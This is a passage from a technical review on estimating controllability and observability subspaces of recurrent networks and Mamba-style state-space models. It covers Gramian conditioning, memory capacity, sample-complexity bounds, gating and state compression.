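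Dobriban and Owen replace the shuffling in parallel analysis with a calculation from random matrix theory and subtract each accepted dimension before testing the next. They judged that this version still chose too many dimensions on human genetic data, so they also raised the threshold. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

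The test has a more basic problem when applied to gradients. Suppose each hidden unit affects the output independently and equally strongly. In a table of gradients with one row per sample and one column per unit, the columns are then unrelated, so shuffling changes nothing and the test reports no dimensions, even though every direction affects the output. Parallel analysis detects whether units vary together, not whether they affect the output. For records of states and outputs, a better test keeps each record intact and shifts one in time relative to the other by a large random amount, which destroys only the link between them.

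### Agreement between two halves of the data

Another approach is to split the contexts in half, estimate an r-dimensional subspace from each half, and compare the two subspaces through their principal angles. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of these angles. If the largest angle is only a few degrees, the two estimates nearly coincide in all r dimensions.

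The agreement between the two halves should be compared with chance. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional state, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is r/n. Some overlap is unavoidable when r is large. Two 90-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional state share at least 80 dimensions, so at least 80 of their principal angles are zero whatever the data. Stopping at the first r that fails can also miss agreement at a larger r. In the example with scores of 1.01 and 0.99, the halves may disagree completely about the leading direction but agree almost perfectly about the plane spanned by the top two directions.

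Checking whether two halves of the data agree requires no assumption about how the noise is distributed, which makes it the most useful of these checks for a trained network. However, it can detect only errors that differ between the halves. It misses errors caused by a perturbation that is too large or a gradient that the training code truncates, because these distort both halves in the same way. Averaging over contexts can also shrink the measured effect of a direction that matters only in rare contexts until it falls below any threshold.

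### How forming a Gramian loses small singular values

The eigenvalues of W_o are the squares of the singular values of O. If the largest singular value of O is 1,000 times the smallest, the largest eigenvalue of W_o is a million times the smallest. When this ratio, called the condition number, is too large, computer arithmetic loses the small values to rounding error.

Suppose two hidden units each have an effect of 1 on the first output, and each also affects a different later output by 0.0001. The rows of O are (1, 1), (0.0001, 0) and (0, 0.0001), and its singular values are 1.41 and 0.0001. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent 0.0001, but the diagonal entries of OᵀO are 1.00000001, which rounds to 1 in 32 bits. All four entries of OᵀO then equal 1, so the computed matrix has rank 1 and the second dimension is lost.

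In 32-bit arithmetic, forming the Gramian generally loses singular values smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁴ times the largest, while working with O directly loses only those below about 10⁻⁷ times the largest. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limits are roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The product W_c W_o has the same problem. It is also not symmetric, so rounding can make some of its eigenvalues negative or complex.

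Square-root methods avoid this by decomposing the factors O and K instead of forming the Gramians. The leading right singular vectors of O span the observability subspace, and the leading left singular vectors of K span the controllability subspace. If the kicks have several scales and signs, the experimenter divides the responses for each combination by the square root of the number of combinations, then stacks them. The Hankel singular values come from the product OK, as before. If that product is too large to decompose, the experimenter can write O = Q₁R₁ and Kᵀ = Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ have orthonormal columns, and decompose R₁R₂ᵀ, which has at most n rows and columns.

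Software often computes a square root of a Gramian that it has already formed. That doesn't recover anything the rounding removed.

### Networks that seemed to forget

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, found that poor numerical conditioning had led to wrong conclusions in a whole line of research on echo state networks. These recurrent networks have random recurrent and input weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. Their memory capacity at lag τ is the share of the variance of the input τ steps ago that the best linear readout of the present state can recover. The total over all lags lies between 1 and n, the number of hidden units.

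*Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) proved that the total memory capacity of a linear network with independent inputs equals the rank of its controllability matrix K. Later work proved that K has full rank with probability one if the entries of A and B come from ordinary continuous distributions, so almost every such network has a total memory capacity of exactly n.

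Published measurements were often lower, and researchers looked for designs that would raise them. For example, in *Input Representation in Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics*, Verzelli, Alippi and colleagues (2020) compared the numerical rank of the controllability matrix across designs, using software that treats singular values below a threshold as zero. They concluded that the best design joins the units in a ring.

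Ballarin and colleagues traced the shortfall to the formula that such measurements use. With one input channel, the capacity at lag τ is

MC_τ = Bᵀ(Aᵀ)^τ W_c⁻¹ A^τ B

Summed over all lags, this is the trace of W_c⁻¹W_c, which is n. But a computer has to invert W_c, and for common random designs many of the eigenvalues of W_c are below the precision of 64-bit numbers. Each new column of K is almost a linear combination of the earlier ones. Ballarin and colleagues found that after k steps, the part of the new column orthogonal to the earlier ones has a length close to the product of the k largest eigenvalue magnitudes of A. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.9, as they roughly are for a large random matrix, this product is about 0.000003 after 50 steps in a network of 100 units. If all the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.9, it is about 0.005.

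They tested networks of 100 units in which the largest eigenvalue had magnitude 0.9. The true answer is 100 in every row.

| Recurrent weights | Numerical rank | Memory from inverting W_c | Memory from their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 76 | 76 | 100 |
| Uniform | 73 | 72 | 100 |
| Sparse Gaussian | 69 | 68 to 69 | 100 |
| Orthogonal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For sparse Gaussian weights, the shortfall was almost the same with four distributions of input weights. The ring avoids this shortfall because its eigenvalues all have the same magnitude. For a ring of 100 units that multiplies its values by 0.9 at each step, the condition number of W_c is about a billion, which is small enough for 64-bit arithmetic.

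Simulating the network instead gives an error in the opposite direction. Each lag adds a positive bias of about the number of units divided by the number of time steps. For 100 units, 500 lags and 10,000 time steps, this formula implies a total excess of about 5.

Ballarin and colleagues use a factored method that avoids the matrix inversion. They truncate K to a finite number of columns and compute its singular value decomposition, K = UΣVᵀ. Substituting this into the formula for MC_τ, the memory capacity at lag τ, cancels U and Σ and leaves a diagonal entry of VVᵀ. The resulting capacity curves sometimes rise with the lag, although the true capacity never does. Ballarin and colleagues also proved that the capacity at each lag doesn't depend on the input weights, as long as the controllability matrix has full rank, so they averaged the curves over 1,000 random choices of input weights. The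 averaged curves decline steadily.

The totals of 100 are weak evidence of full rank, because V always has n orthonormal columns and the diagonal of VVᵀ therefore always adds up to n. In the three-direction example, no input reaches h₃, but the method would still give a total of three instead of two. The method assumes full rank, which the theorems guarantee for these networks, so it can't test whether another network has full rank.

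### When full rank is too weak to matter

The proofs establish the exact rank of these networks, but even a reachable direction can be useless in practice. If inputs move the state along it by only 10⁻¹², a readout needs weights of around 10¹² to use it, and those weights amplify every rounding error. Verzelli and colleagues also tested recall, using readouts trained on 1,000 time steps. Ring networks have no higher exact rank than random ones, but past inputs were easier to recover from their states. Recall from random networks of 100 units failed at shorter lags, while recall from ring networks lasted until a lag of about 100 and then dropped abruptly. Limited precision and training data affected this test too, but they also affect any practical use of such networks.

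Weak directions may be unavoidable when a large state has few inputs and outputs. Sun and Wang cite an upper limit on the smallest nonzero Hankel singular value. With 100 state dimensions, one input and one output, the limit is about 0.000005 when the largest entries of B and C are 1. As stated, it can't hold for every stable system, because a chain of 100 units that passes each input along and outputs it at the end has 100 Hankel singular values of exactly 1. A steep decline in these values is much more plausible for units that only decay, as in the three-direction example.

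In nonlinear networks, even the number of usable dimensions depends on the inputs. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) proved this in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* for networks that are linear near zero and saturate completely. They considered inputs that have a fixed size and a random sign. If the inputs are small enough, the memory capacity is n, the number of units. If they are large enough, every unit saturates, so the state depends only on the sign of the latest input and the memory capacity is 1. Simulations with 30 units showed the same drop. Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has no practical value for comparing networks.

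### Choosing the threshold from the question

Dobriban and Owen point out that the right number of dimensions depends on the goal, and that the best number for reconstructing a signal can be much smaller than the true one. The same applies to hidden states. A high threshold gives a compact description but omits real directions. For studying edits, the threshold can be based on the smallest output change that matters. If edits have size 2 and total output changes below 0.01 are irrelevant, singular values of O below 0.005 are also irrelevant, whether or not they are real.

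To show that an edit is harmless, an experimenter needs an upper limit on its effect more than a count of dimensions. If the experimenter discards every direction after the first r, a unit kick anywhere in the discarded subspace changes the outputs by at most the next measured singular value plus ‖E‖. In the two-step example, discarding the second direction gives a limit of 0.114 + 0.1, or about 0.21, which only a more accurate measurement can lower.

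## How much data and computation does a large hidden state demand?

A more accurate measurement usually takes more runs, and in a large network a method may be impractical because it needs too many runs or too much memory to store their results. The table shows what each method requires for a network with n state entries, m input channels and q output channels, over a horizon of T steps and at P operating points. The number of random combinations is s, and N is the length of an ordinary record. The last two columns are for one operating point and omit constant factors.

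| Method | Runs | Numbers to store | Arithmetic to decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicks to every state entry (W_o) | 2nP forward | nqT, or n² for the Gramian | n²qT |
| Pulses into every input (W_c) | 2mTP forward | nmT, or n² for the Gramian | nmT × the smaller of n and mT |
| Random output combinations (W_o) | sP backward | ns | ns² |
| Random input combinations (W_c) | sP forward | ns | ns² |
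| Impulse response, constant Jacobians | 2mP forward | mqT² for the Hankel matrix | mqT³ × the smaller of m and q |
| Ordinary records | N steps, no perturbations | T²(m+q)² | NT²(m+q)² |

### A state with 1,024 entries

For a GRU with 1,024 units, 50,000 word scores as outputs and a horizon of 100 steps, perturbing every unit in both directions takes 2,048 forward runs at each operating point. The matrix O has about five billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Adding up the Gramian step by step needs only 4 megabytes for the result, but it squares the singular values, so the small ones are lost to rounding error.

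With random output combinations, the amount of computation depends on how many directions matter. *Efficient Algorithms for Eigensystem Realization using Randomized SVD* (Minster, Saibaba and colleagues, 2020) approximates a matrix by its r leading directions, using r random vectors plus a margin of typically 20 or fewer. Finding 30 directions would therefore take about 50 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward runs, and all 50 can share one forward run, so the total is about a twentieth of the computation needed for the kicks.

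The effective rank can understate the number of passes needed. For the previous section's list of 50 smoothly falling singular values, the effective rank was 5.3, but 22 directions made up 99% of the summed squares. Capturing them would take up to about 42 passes.

A second stage gives accurate scores within the subspace spanned by the gradients. The experimenter computes an orthonormal basis Q for the gradients, pushes each column of Q forward with a Jacobian-vector product, and decomposes the responses. If the singular values fall slowly, extra rounds of forward and backward passes before this stage make the subspace more accurate. A direction with half the largest singular value has a relative weight of 1/2 in the first sketch, 1/8 after one extra round and 1/32 after two. Minster and colleagues found that at most two rounds gave enough accuracy for their purposes.

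A sketch leaves out the weak directions, but we can estimate the total W_o score outside the estimated subspace from a few fresh gradients. We subtract the part of each gradient that lies in the subspace and average the squared lengths of the remainders. No single direction outside the subspace can score more than the total.

Using 1,000 operating points would raise the number of kicked runs to two million. Gradients need much less computation if the experimenter only wants the average Gramian, because each one can come from a different operating point. The sample may then miss a direction that matters at only one of the thousand points.

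### When the Gramian does not fit in memory

Mamba-2 has a much larger state. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026), which presents a method for pruning that state, reports a size of about 100 megabytes for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, up from 12 megabytes for a first-generation Mamba of the same size. That is about 25 million numbers, spread over 48 layers. Each layer has 64 heads, which are parallel recurrences, and each head stores a 64-by-128 table. Perturbing every entry in both directions at one operating point would take about 50 million runs, or about 58 days at ten runs a second.

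| What to store | Numbers | Size at four bytes each | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gramian | 630 trillion | 2.5 petabytes | Nothing |
| One Gramian per layer | 13 trillion | 53 terabytes | Links between layers |
| One Gramian per head | 206 billion | 820 gigabytes | Links between heads as well |
| 100 gradients of the full state | 2.5 billion | 10 gigabytes | Directions outside the sketch |
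| One 128-by-128 Gramian per head | 50 million | 200 megabytes | Everything after the layer's own readout |
| One score per state column | 6,144 | 25 kilobytes | All links between columns |

The 100 gradients are a low-rank factor of the Gramian, so the experimenter never forms the full matrix. Decomposing the gradients takes about 250 billion operations, which is quick on a modern graphics processor. This is the only option that fits on one machine and keeps links between layers.

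Dividing the state into blocks can make the estimated score too high or too low. Suppose h₁ and h₃ in the three-direction example belong to different blocks, so the estimate omits their cross term of 3.57. A unit kick along either diagonal between them then has an estimated score of 4.02, but the true score is 7.59 if the kick raises both h₁ and h₃, and 0.45 if it raises one and lowers the other. The true score can be anywhere from zero to the estimate multiplied by the number of blocks.

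The small Gramian for each head uses the structure of the recurrence. All 64 rows of the table decay by the same factor at each step, and the layer reads them with the same vector C_t. One 128-by-128 matrix therefore serves every row:

W_o = Σ d_k² C_k C_kᵀ

Here d_k is the product of the decay factors between the chosen moment and step k, and C_k is the read vector written as a column. With the layer's inputs fixed, the expression is exact for what the recurrence reads out, but it also includes readouts that later layers ignore.

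Menezes and Kyrillidis reduce storage the most. They keep one score per column, computed from the squared state entries and the squared read vector at the same step, so the score ignores later readouts. They restrict the score to the diagonal because the columns evolve independently, but states that evolve independently can still have cross terms, as h₁ and h₃ do. Their method needs 15 gigabytes of memory for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 45 for a gradient-based pruning method.

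Some of those 45 gigabytes probably hold gradients for the weights, which adjoint snapshots don't need. Backpropagation through a long horizon still needs a lot of memory, because storing a 100-megabyte state at each of 1,000 steps takes 100 gigabytes. Storing every 32nd state and recomputing the rest when needed cuts this to about 6 gigabytes, but adds roughly one more forward run.

### Products with a Hankel matrix

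When the Jacobians are constant, the Hankel matrix H has repeated entries, which can be used to reduce computation further. Multiplying H by a vector is then a convolution, which a fast Fourier transform can compute from the Markov parameters without building H. Minster and colleagues use this method to multiply H by random vectors. *Large-Scale System Identification Using a Randomized SVD* (2021) also uses a randomised decomposition in Ho and Kalman's procedure, but treats H as a general dense matrix.

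With 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 1,000 lags, H has 400 million entries but only about 800,000 distinct ones. By Minster and colleagues' formulas, a full decomposition takes on the order of 8 trillion operations, while their method takes about 300 million for 50 directions. A gated network loses most of this advantage because its responses don't repeat along the diagonals.

### What drives the error in Ho and Kalman's procedure

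If the network has no noise, the experimenter needs only enough runs to fill the matrix. With sampled tokens, dropout or passive records, the experimenter also has to average out noise. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) bounds the resulting error for a stable linear system driven by white noise.

Their method first regresses each output on the last T inputs to estimate G, the first T Markov parameters side by side. With high probability,

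‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ ((σ_z + σ_e + σ_w‖F‖) / σ_u) √(N₀/N)

The input has standard deviation σ_u and the measurement noise has standard deviation σ_z. Noise of size σ_w enters the state, and ‖F‖ measures how strongly it reaches the output. The term σ_e accounts for what remains of the state from T steps earlier. Ignoring logarithmic factors, N₀ grows in proportion to T(m + q + n).

A longer horizon shrinks σ_e but adds coefficients to estimate. In simulations with five state dimensions, a horizon of 18 was best without noise, while a horizon of 6 was less affected by increasing noise and did better with very little data. The horizon has to grow with the system's memory, in proportion to −1/log ρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A. This expression is about 10 steps for ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 for ρ = 0.999. Apart from factors like this one, the amount of data needed to estimate the whole Hankel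 matrix does not depend on n when no noise enters the state.

Recovering A, B and C is harder. Let σ_min be the smallest nonzero singular value of H. If the error in H is at most σ_min/4, then the error in A, in suitably rotated coordinates, is at most

50 √(n‖Ĥ − H‖) ‖H‖ / σ_min^(3/2)

The error in H is proportional to 1/√N, so a singular value ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data just to meet the condition. When the input feeds h₃ with a weight of 0.001, the example's two Hankel singular values are 5.26 and 0.00035. Recovering both would take about 200 million times as much data as recovering the first alone.

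*Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (Zheng and Li, 2020) studies many short runs that all restart from zero, which is easy to arrange with a trained network. Its bound also covers unstable systems, and it doesn't depend on ρ if no noise enters the state. The bound requires more than 8mT runs, or over 800,000 for an embedding with m = 1,024 entries and a horizon of T = 100, although Zheng and Li acknowledge that this is too high by a factor of about T. In a noise-free linear network, 1,024 single pulses would give the same responses exactly.

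These results assume that the number of state dimensions is known. *Efficient learning of hidden state LTI state space models of unknown order* (2022) gives an estimator that recovers an unknown number with high probability, though the later *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) reports finding no finite-sample analysis of such procedures.

A system with few inputs and outputs can also need more data. In *Finite Sample Analysis of MIMO Systems Identification*, Sun, Li and Mo (2023) proved this for units that decay at different real rates without interacting. When the inputs have limited energy and the outputs are noisy, any unbiased estimate of those rates needs a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in n/(mq). They also simulated heat flow with four heat sources and one sensor. The error in the estimated eigenvalues stayed above 0.3 after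 10,000 runs, even though only three state dimensions were both controllable and observable and no true eigenvalue exceeded 0.85. A network with a wide embedding and many outputs has a small n/(mq), so we can infer little about it from this result.

### Chains that are exponentially hard to learn

Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) showed in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* that the problem can still be hard when the whole state is recorded. They used a chain of n units. The input enters unit n, which drives unit n−1, and so on down to unit 1. Each unit keeps a fraction ρ of its own value and adds a fraction ρ of its neighbour's, with ρ now below 0.5. Noise enters unit 1 directly. The task is to learn the strength of the last link, from unit 2 to unit 1.

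Suppose ρ is 0.25, the chain has ten units and the input is held at 1. Unit 10 settles at 1/3, unit 9 at 1/9 and unit 2 at about 0.00005, so unit 2's effect on unit 1 is tiny compared with noise of size 1. Estimating the link from unit 2 to unit 1 to within 0.1 would take about 39 billion samples, and each extra unit in the chain multiplies that number by nine.

A stronger input can reduce the number of samples needed. If the input is 20,000 times larger, unit 2 settles near 1 and about 100 samples are enough, but the input's energy per step is 400 million times larger. Tsiamis and Pappas describe this as a choice between exponentially many samples and exponentially large inputs. In a nonlinear network, saturation usually rules out such large inputs.

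They proved that, in the worst case, the minimum number of samples any algorithm needs grows in proportion to 4ⁿ, where n is the number of units. Going from 10 units to 20 therefore raises it about a million times. The proof compares two chains that differ only in the last link and shows that their records are almost impossible to tell apart. It covers only systems for which the smallest change that would make them uncontrollable shrinks no faster than 1/n. Without that restriction, one link can be arbitrarily weak, and no finite number of samples is always enough.

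The important quantity is the number of steps that inputs or noise need to reach every state direction. Tsiamis and Pappas proved that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with this number, rather than with n. In their simulations, the number of samples grew polynomially for a chain with inputs at every second unit, but still appeared to grow exponentially for a chain with inputs at its end and middle.

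### Why switching raises the cost

All these bounds assume constant Jacobians. In a linear switched system, a signal selects one of several matrices A at each step, much as tokens do in a recurrent language model. In *A finite-sample bound for identifying partially observed linear switched systems*, Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2025) derived an error bound for identifying such a system from a single record with a known, random switching signal.

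A pulse now has a different response for each sequence of modes that follows it. With two modes, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps. Testing each mode separately isn't enough. In an example from Rácz and colleagues, neither mode alone responds to an input, but a pulse followed by a switch from the second mode to the first produces a response, and only that response reveals one of the system's parameters.

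The algorithm by Rácz and colleagues needs only about n² Markov parameters, where n is the state dimension, instead of exponentially many, but finding a suitable set can take an exponential search. The error falls as 1/√N. They describe the bound as polynomial in n, but its constant also contains the factor p*^(−(2n+1)), where p* is the probability of the rarest mode. With two equally likely modes and ten state dimensions, that factor is about two million, because a particular sequence of 21 modes appears only about once in every two million steps.

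The bound also requires strong stability, meaning that every mode must shrink the state, in a suitable norm, by a factor greater than the number of modes. With two modes, the state must shrink to less than half its size at each step. If each of 50,000 tokens selected its own mode, the state would have to shrink to less than 1/50,000 of its size, so the bound cannot apply to any language model with a useful memory.

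### What changes when the experimenter can set the state

The chain is no longer exponentially hard to estimate if the experimenter can kick unit 2 directly. A kick of 1 moves unit 1 by 0.25 at the next step. Without noise, one run is enough to measure the link. With noise of size 1, about 100 repeats give the accuracy that previously required 39 billion samples. Tsiamis and Pappas prove more generally that polynomially many samples are enough when inputs or noise excite every state direction directly.

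The limit that Sun and colleagues proved also does not apply if the experimenter can both set and record the state, because kicking each unit and recording the next state gives A one column at a time. If only outputs are available, part of the problem remains. Kicks can reach any direction in the state space, but some directions may barely affect the outputs, so with few outputs O can still have singular values far below the noise.

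Perturbing the hidden state directly doesn't make W_c easier to measure either, because W_c describes what inputs can do. In a chain of 20 units, an input of 1 moves unit 2 by less than a billionth. If unit 2 already has a value near 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds that change away. A Jacobian-vector product can still measure the change because it doesn't require subtracting the unperturbed response from the perturbed one.

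For switched systems, replaying a stored input sequence avoids the wait for a rare combination of modes, but the number of combinations stays the same, and each may need its own measurement.

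## How far do the subspaces change with the operating point and the input?

Replaying a stored run measures the subspaces for that run only. The more the Jacobians differ in another run, the less well the measurement applies there, and most recurrent networks contain gates, which are designed to change the Jacobians.

### How gates enter the Jacobians

A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and hidden state, that multiplies some other signal. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write out the equations and Jacobians for both common designs. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and σ for the sigmoid function, a GRU computes

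z = σ(U_z h + W_z u + b_z),  r = σ(U_r h + W_r u + b_r)

q = tanh(U(r ⊙ h) + W u + b),  next h = z ⊙ h + (1 − z) ⊙ q

The update gate z sets how much of each unit's old value survives, and the candidate q replaces the rest. The reset gate r sets how much each old value contributes to the candidates. If D(v) is the diagonal matrix with the vector v on its diagonal, the local Jacobian is

A = D(z) + D((1−z) ⊙ (1−q²)) U [D(r) + D(h ⊙ r ⊙ (1−r)) U_r] + D((h−q) ⊙ z ⊙ (1−z)) U_z

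D(z) carries each unit's value forward, the part containing U passes that value to other units through the reset gate, and the part containing U_z describes the value's effect on the update gates.

Suppose the output depends only on unit 2, unit 1 can reach unit 2 only through the candidate, and the gates respond only to the input. With the same weights, unit 1's effect on unit 2 is 99 times smaller when unit 1's reset gate is at 0.01 than when it is at 0.99, so unit 1's W_o score by this route is almost 10,000 times smaller. Gates also affect what inputs can reach. A unit whose update gate is at 1 keeps its old value whatever the candidate is, so a small change to the input can't move it at that step.

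An LSTM can hide information for longer. Its cell state c and hidden state h follow

next c = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ q,  next h = o ⊙ tanh(next c)

where f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. While the output gate is shut, a change to a cell entry stays in that entry and affects nothing else. Suppose the forget gate is at 0.98 throughout and the output gate stays shut until it opens fully at the 20th step. If the cell value is small and the output copies the hidden unit, the cell entry's W_o score is zero for any horizon that ends before the gate opens, and about 0.45 for one that ends at that step. The token that opens the gate may not have arrived when the experimenter kicks the state, so the same hidden state can have a different observability subspace for each continuation of the text.

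In a selective state-space model such as Mamba, each layer follows

h(t+1) = A(u(t)) h(t) + B(u(t)) u(t),  y(t) = C(u(t)) h(t)

*TIDES* (2026) lists the quantities a designer can make input-dependent: the decay rates, the write and read vectors, and the step size, which scales both the decay and the amount written. None of them depends on the layer's own state, so the Jacobian has no counterpart to the GRU's U_r and U_z terms. W_o therefore needs no small-change approximation within one layer, as with the Jacobian lens. But perturbing one layer's state changes the inputs of later layers, and therefore those layers' coefficients. W_c still needs the approximation because an input pulse changes the coefficients of the layer that receives it.

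### One run, one resting point or a whole data set

Let Φ(k, τ) = A(k−1) … A(τ), the matrix that carries a small change at step τ forward to step k. It is the identity when k = τ. The Gramians at τ along one run are

W_o(τ) = Σ Φ(k, τ)ᵀ C(k)ᵀ C(k) Φ(k, τ), for k from τ to τ+T−1

W_c(τ) = Σ Φ(τ, j+1) B(j) B(j)ᵀ Φ(τ, j+1)ᵀ, for j from τ−T to τ−1

If the end of the horizon stays fixed, W_o can also be computed backwards, one step at a time:

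W_o(τ) = C(τ)ᵀC(τ) + A(τ)ᵀ W_o(τ+1) A(τ)

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses a similar backward recurrence in Mamba to score how strongly each token influences all later outputs.

An alternative that takes less computation is to hold the input constant until the state stops changing. The Jacobians are then constant, and the two linear matrix equations from the first section give the Gramians. For a GRU, however, the U_z term disappears at a resting point, because each unit equals its candidate (unless its update gate is exactly 1) and h − q is therefore zero. Can and colleagues point out that the update gate does not affect where the resting points are.

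Away from rest, the missing term can be the largest one. For example, a unit might have a value of 0.8, a candidate of −0.5 and an update gate at 0.5. The unit feeds into its own gate with a weight of 4 but doesn't affect its own candidate. If the unit's value rises slightly, half of the change carries over directly. The rise also opens the gate further, which adds (0.8 + 0.5) × 0.25 × 4 = 1.3 times the change. The total gain is 1.8, compared with 0.5 at a resting point with the same gate value. The one-step score uses the square of the gain, so it is about 13 times higher.

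Chahine and colleagues suggest averaging A, B and C over the inputs in a data set and computing one pair of Gramians from the averages, because solving for separate Gramians for every input is impractical for compression. They warn that the average system may not be stable, controllable or observable. Averaging can also cancel effects of opposite sign, as it does in the Jacobian lens.

Averaging the Gramians avoids this cancellation, so the range of the average W_o contains the observability subspace of each context in the sample. Applying a threshold to the average can then remove some observable directions.

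### Ninety-nine contexts to one

Suppose a hidden state has two units, and a gate passes unit 1 to the output in 99% of contexts and unit 2 in the other 1%. W_o is diag(1, 0) in the common contexts and diag(0, 1) in the rare ones, so it has rank one in every context. Its average over contexts is diag(0.99, 0.01), so a rule that retains 99% of the energy keeps unit 1 and deletes unit 2.

That's a reasonable choice if the aim is a small average error, since it loses 1% of the total squared output. But in the rare contexts, the reduced network loses its entire signal. Someone who used the result to choose edits would be wrong about both units in those contexts, because editing unit 1 would do nothing and editing unit 2, which the result treats as negligible, would have full effect.

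In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) cut the state of a trained 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model to a quarter of its size and varied only how they divided the remaining dimensions among layers. Two divisions gave almost the same perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, at 29.2 and 28.7. But the model could repeat a five-digit number from earlier in the text in only 8% of trials with one division, compared with 52% with the other. Ordinary text rarely requires such recall, so recall has little effect on an average over ordinary text.

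There are several ways to protect unit 2:

| Remedy | Result in the two-unit example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A separate estimate for each context | Unit 1 or unit 2, as appropriate | Work grows with the number of contexts |
| Union of the subspaces | Both lines, kept separate | Long list, and a new context may match none |
| Clusters of similar contexts | One line for each cluster | Needs a rule for assigning new contexts |
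| Highest score in any context | 1 for both units | A single bad measurement can decide it |

For a planned edit on a known run, a separate estimate makes sense because the experimenter can perturb that run directly. More general claims should distinguish the union of the subspaces from their span. In the example, the union is two lines and the span is the whole plane. A direction outside the span affects the output in none of the sampled contexts, but the span can grow to fill the whole state space as contexts are added. For instance, 100 contexts with ten randomly oriented visible directions each together span a 1,000-dimensional state space.

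Worst-case scores can even cover contexts that nobody sampled. Chahine and colleagues describe Gramians that satisfy an inequality for all inputs at once. On the output side, this means a matrix Q for which

A(u)ᵀ Q A(u) + C(u)ᵀC(u) ≤ Q for every input u

where ≤ means that the left-hand side gives no direction a higher score than Q does. Applying the backward recurrence for W_o step by step shows that vᵀQv is then an upper limit on the score of v on any run. Chahine and colleagues consider the condition too constraining in practice, and a suitable Q may not exist. The limit can also be too loose to help. If all entries of a layer's state share a decay factor that can be as high as 0.999, and the read vector has length at most 1, the simplest Q gives every direction a score of 500.

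Every remedy except such a bound depends on the sample including the rare context. With 100 contexts drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that none uses unit 2. Drawing about 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

### Which parts of Mamba's state matter, window by window

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured how much the important parts of the state change in trained models. In the first version of Mamba, each channel of a layer has its own small state, with 16 entries in these models. Bhattacharya calls the entries modes. They don't interact, so the channel's output is a sum of separate contributions,

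m_i(t) = g(t) C_i(t) h_i(t)

plus a term that bypasses the state. Here g(t) is an output gate. For a window of text, let G be the matrix with entries G_ij = Σ_t m_i(t) m_j(t). Leaving out a set of modes changes the channel's output by a total squared amount equal to the sum of G_ij over every i and j in the set. The off-diagonal entries are needed because contributions can cancel. If two modes contribute 1 and −1 at every step, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. Over 4,464 combinations of model, layer, window and number of modes kept, the formula matched the error in the running layer to about one part in a million.

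The study covered five Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and two Mamba-2 models. In the Mamba-2 models, the formula holds only before a normalisation step that mixes the modes. The text consisted of 96 windows of 1,024 tokens, divided equally among English prose, code and technical writing. Bhattacharya used half of the windows to choose one fixed set of modes, those with the most energy on average. Menezes and Kyrillidis also make a fixed choice, using their score. On the other half of the windows, Bhattacharya compared the fixed set with the modes that had the most energy in each window. Each set contained half of the modes.

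At the most affected layer of each model, the window-specific set's error was 0.44 to 0.57 times that of the fixed set. Other layers were less affected. In the smaller Mamba models, the affected layers were 60% to 75% of the way through the network, and the two sets did equally well in the final layers.

The comparison itself partly produces a ratio below one, because a window's highest-energy modes will nearly always do better on that window than modes chosen elsewhere. The overlap between sets of modes is a more cautious measure. For the 130-million-parameter model, Bhattacharya's median figures imply that two windows from different domains share about 6.6 of their top eight modes, while the two halves of a single window share about 7.0. Random sets would share four. Windows from different domains differed more than windows from the same domain in all 368 layers tested, but in a pilot the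 ratio of these differences was only 1.28, below the criterion of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance.

The strongest evidence comes from freezing one input-dependent signal at a time at its average value and measuring the error ratio again:

| | Mamba 130M, affected layers | Mamba-2 130M, all layers | Mamba-2 780M, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write vector B_t frozen | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
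| Read vector C_t frozen | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size frozen | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

These are medians over layers. With the write vector frozen, one fixed set is almost as good as a new set chosen for each window, so the built-in advantage of choosing a new set each time is small. The step size has little effect because all the modes in a channel share it. It can favour one mode over another only through their decay rates, whereas the write and read vectors have a separate entry for each mode.

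Bhattacharya calls the write vector largely sufficient as well as necessary, which seems too strong. When only the write vector was free to vary, the ratio was 0.87, about a third of the way from 0.96 to 0.70. Much of the effect apparently comes from the write and read vectors acting together.

The write vector belongs to W_c and the read vector to W_o, so most of the measured change is in which modes the input writes to. The modes whose importance changed most were the slow ones, which accumulate input over many time steps. The study is less informative about edits, because their effect depends on W_o. It also covers only individual modes, and a fixed subspace that mixes them can still compress Mamba-2 well, as the next section describes.

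### A selector that has seen the answer

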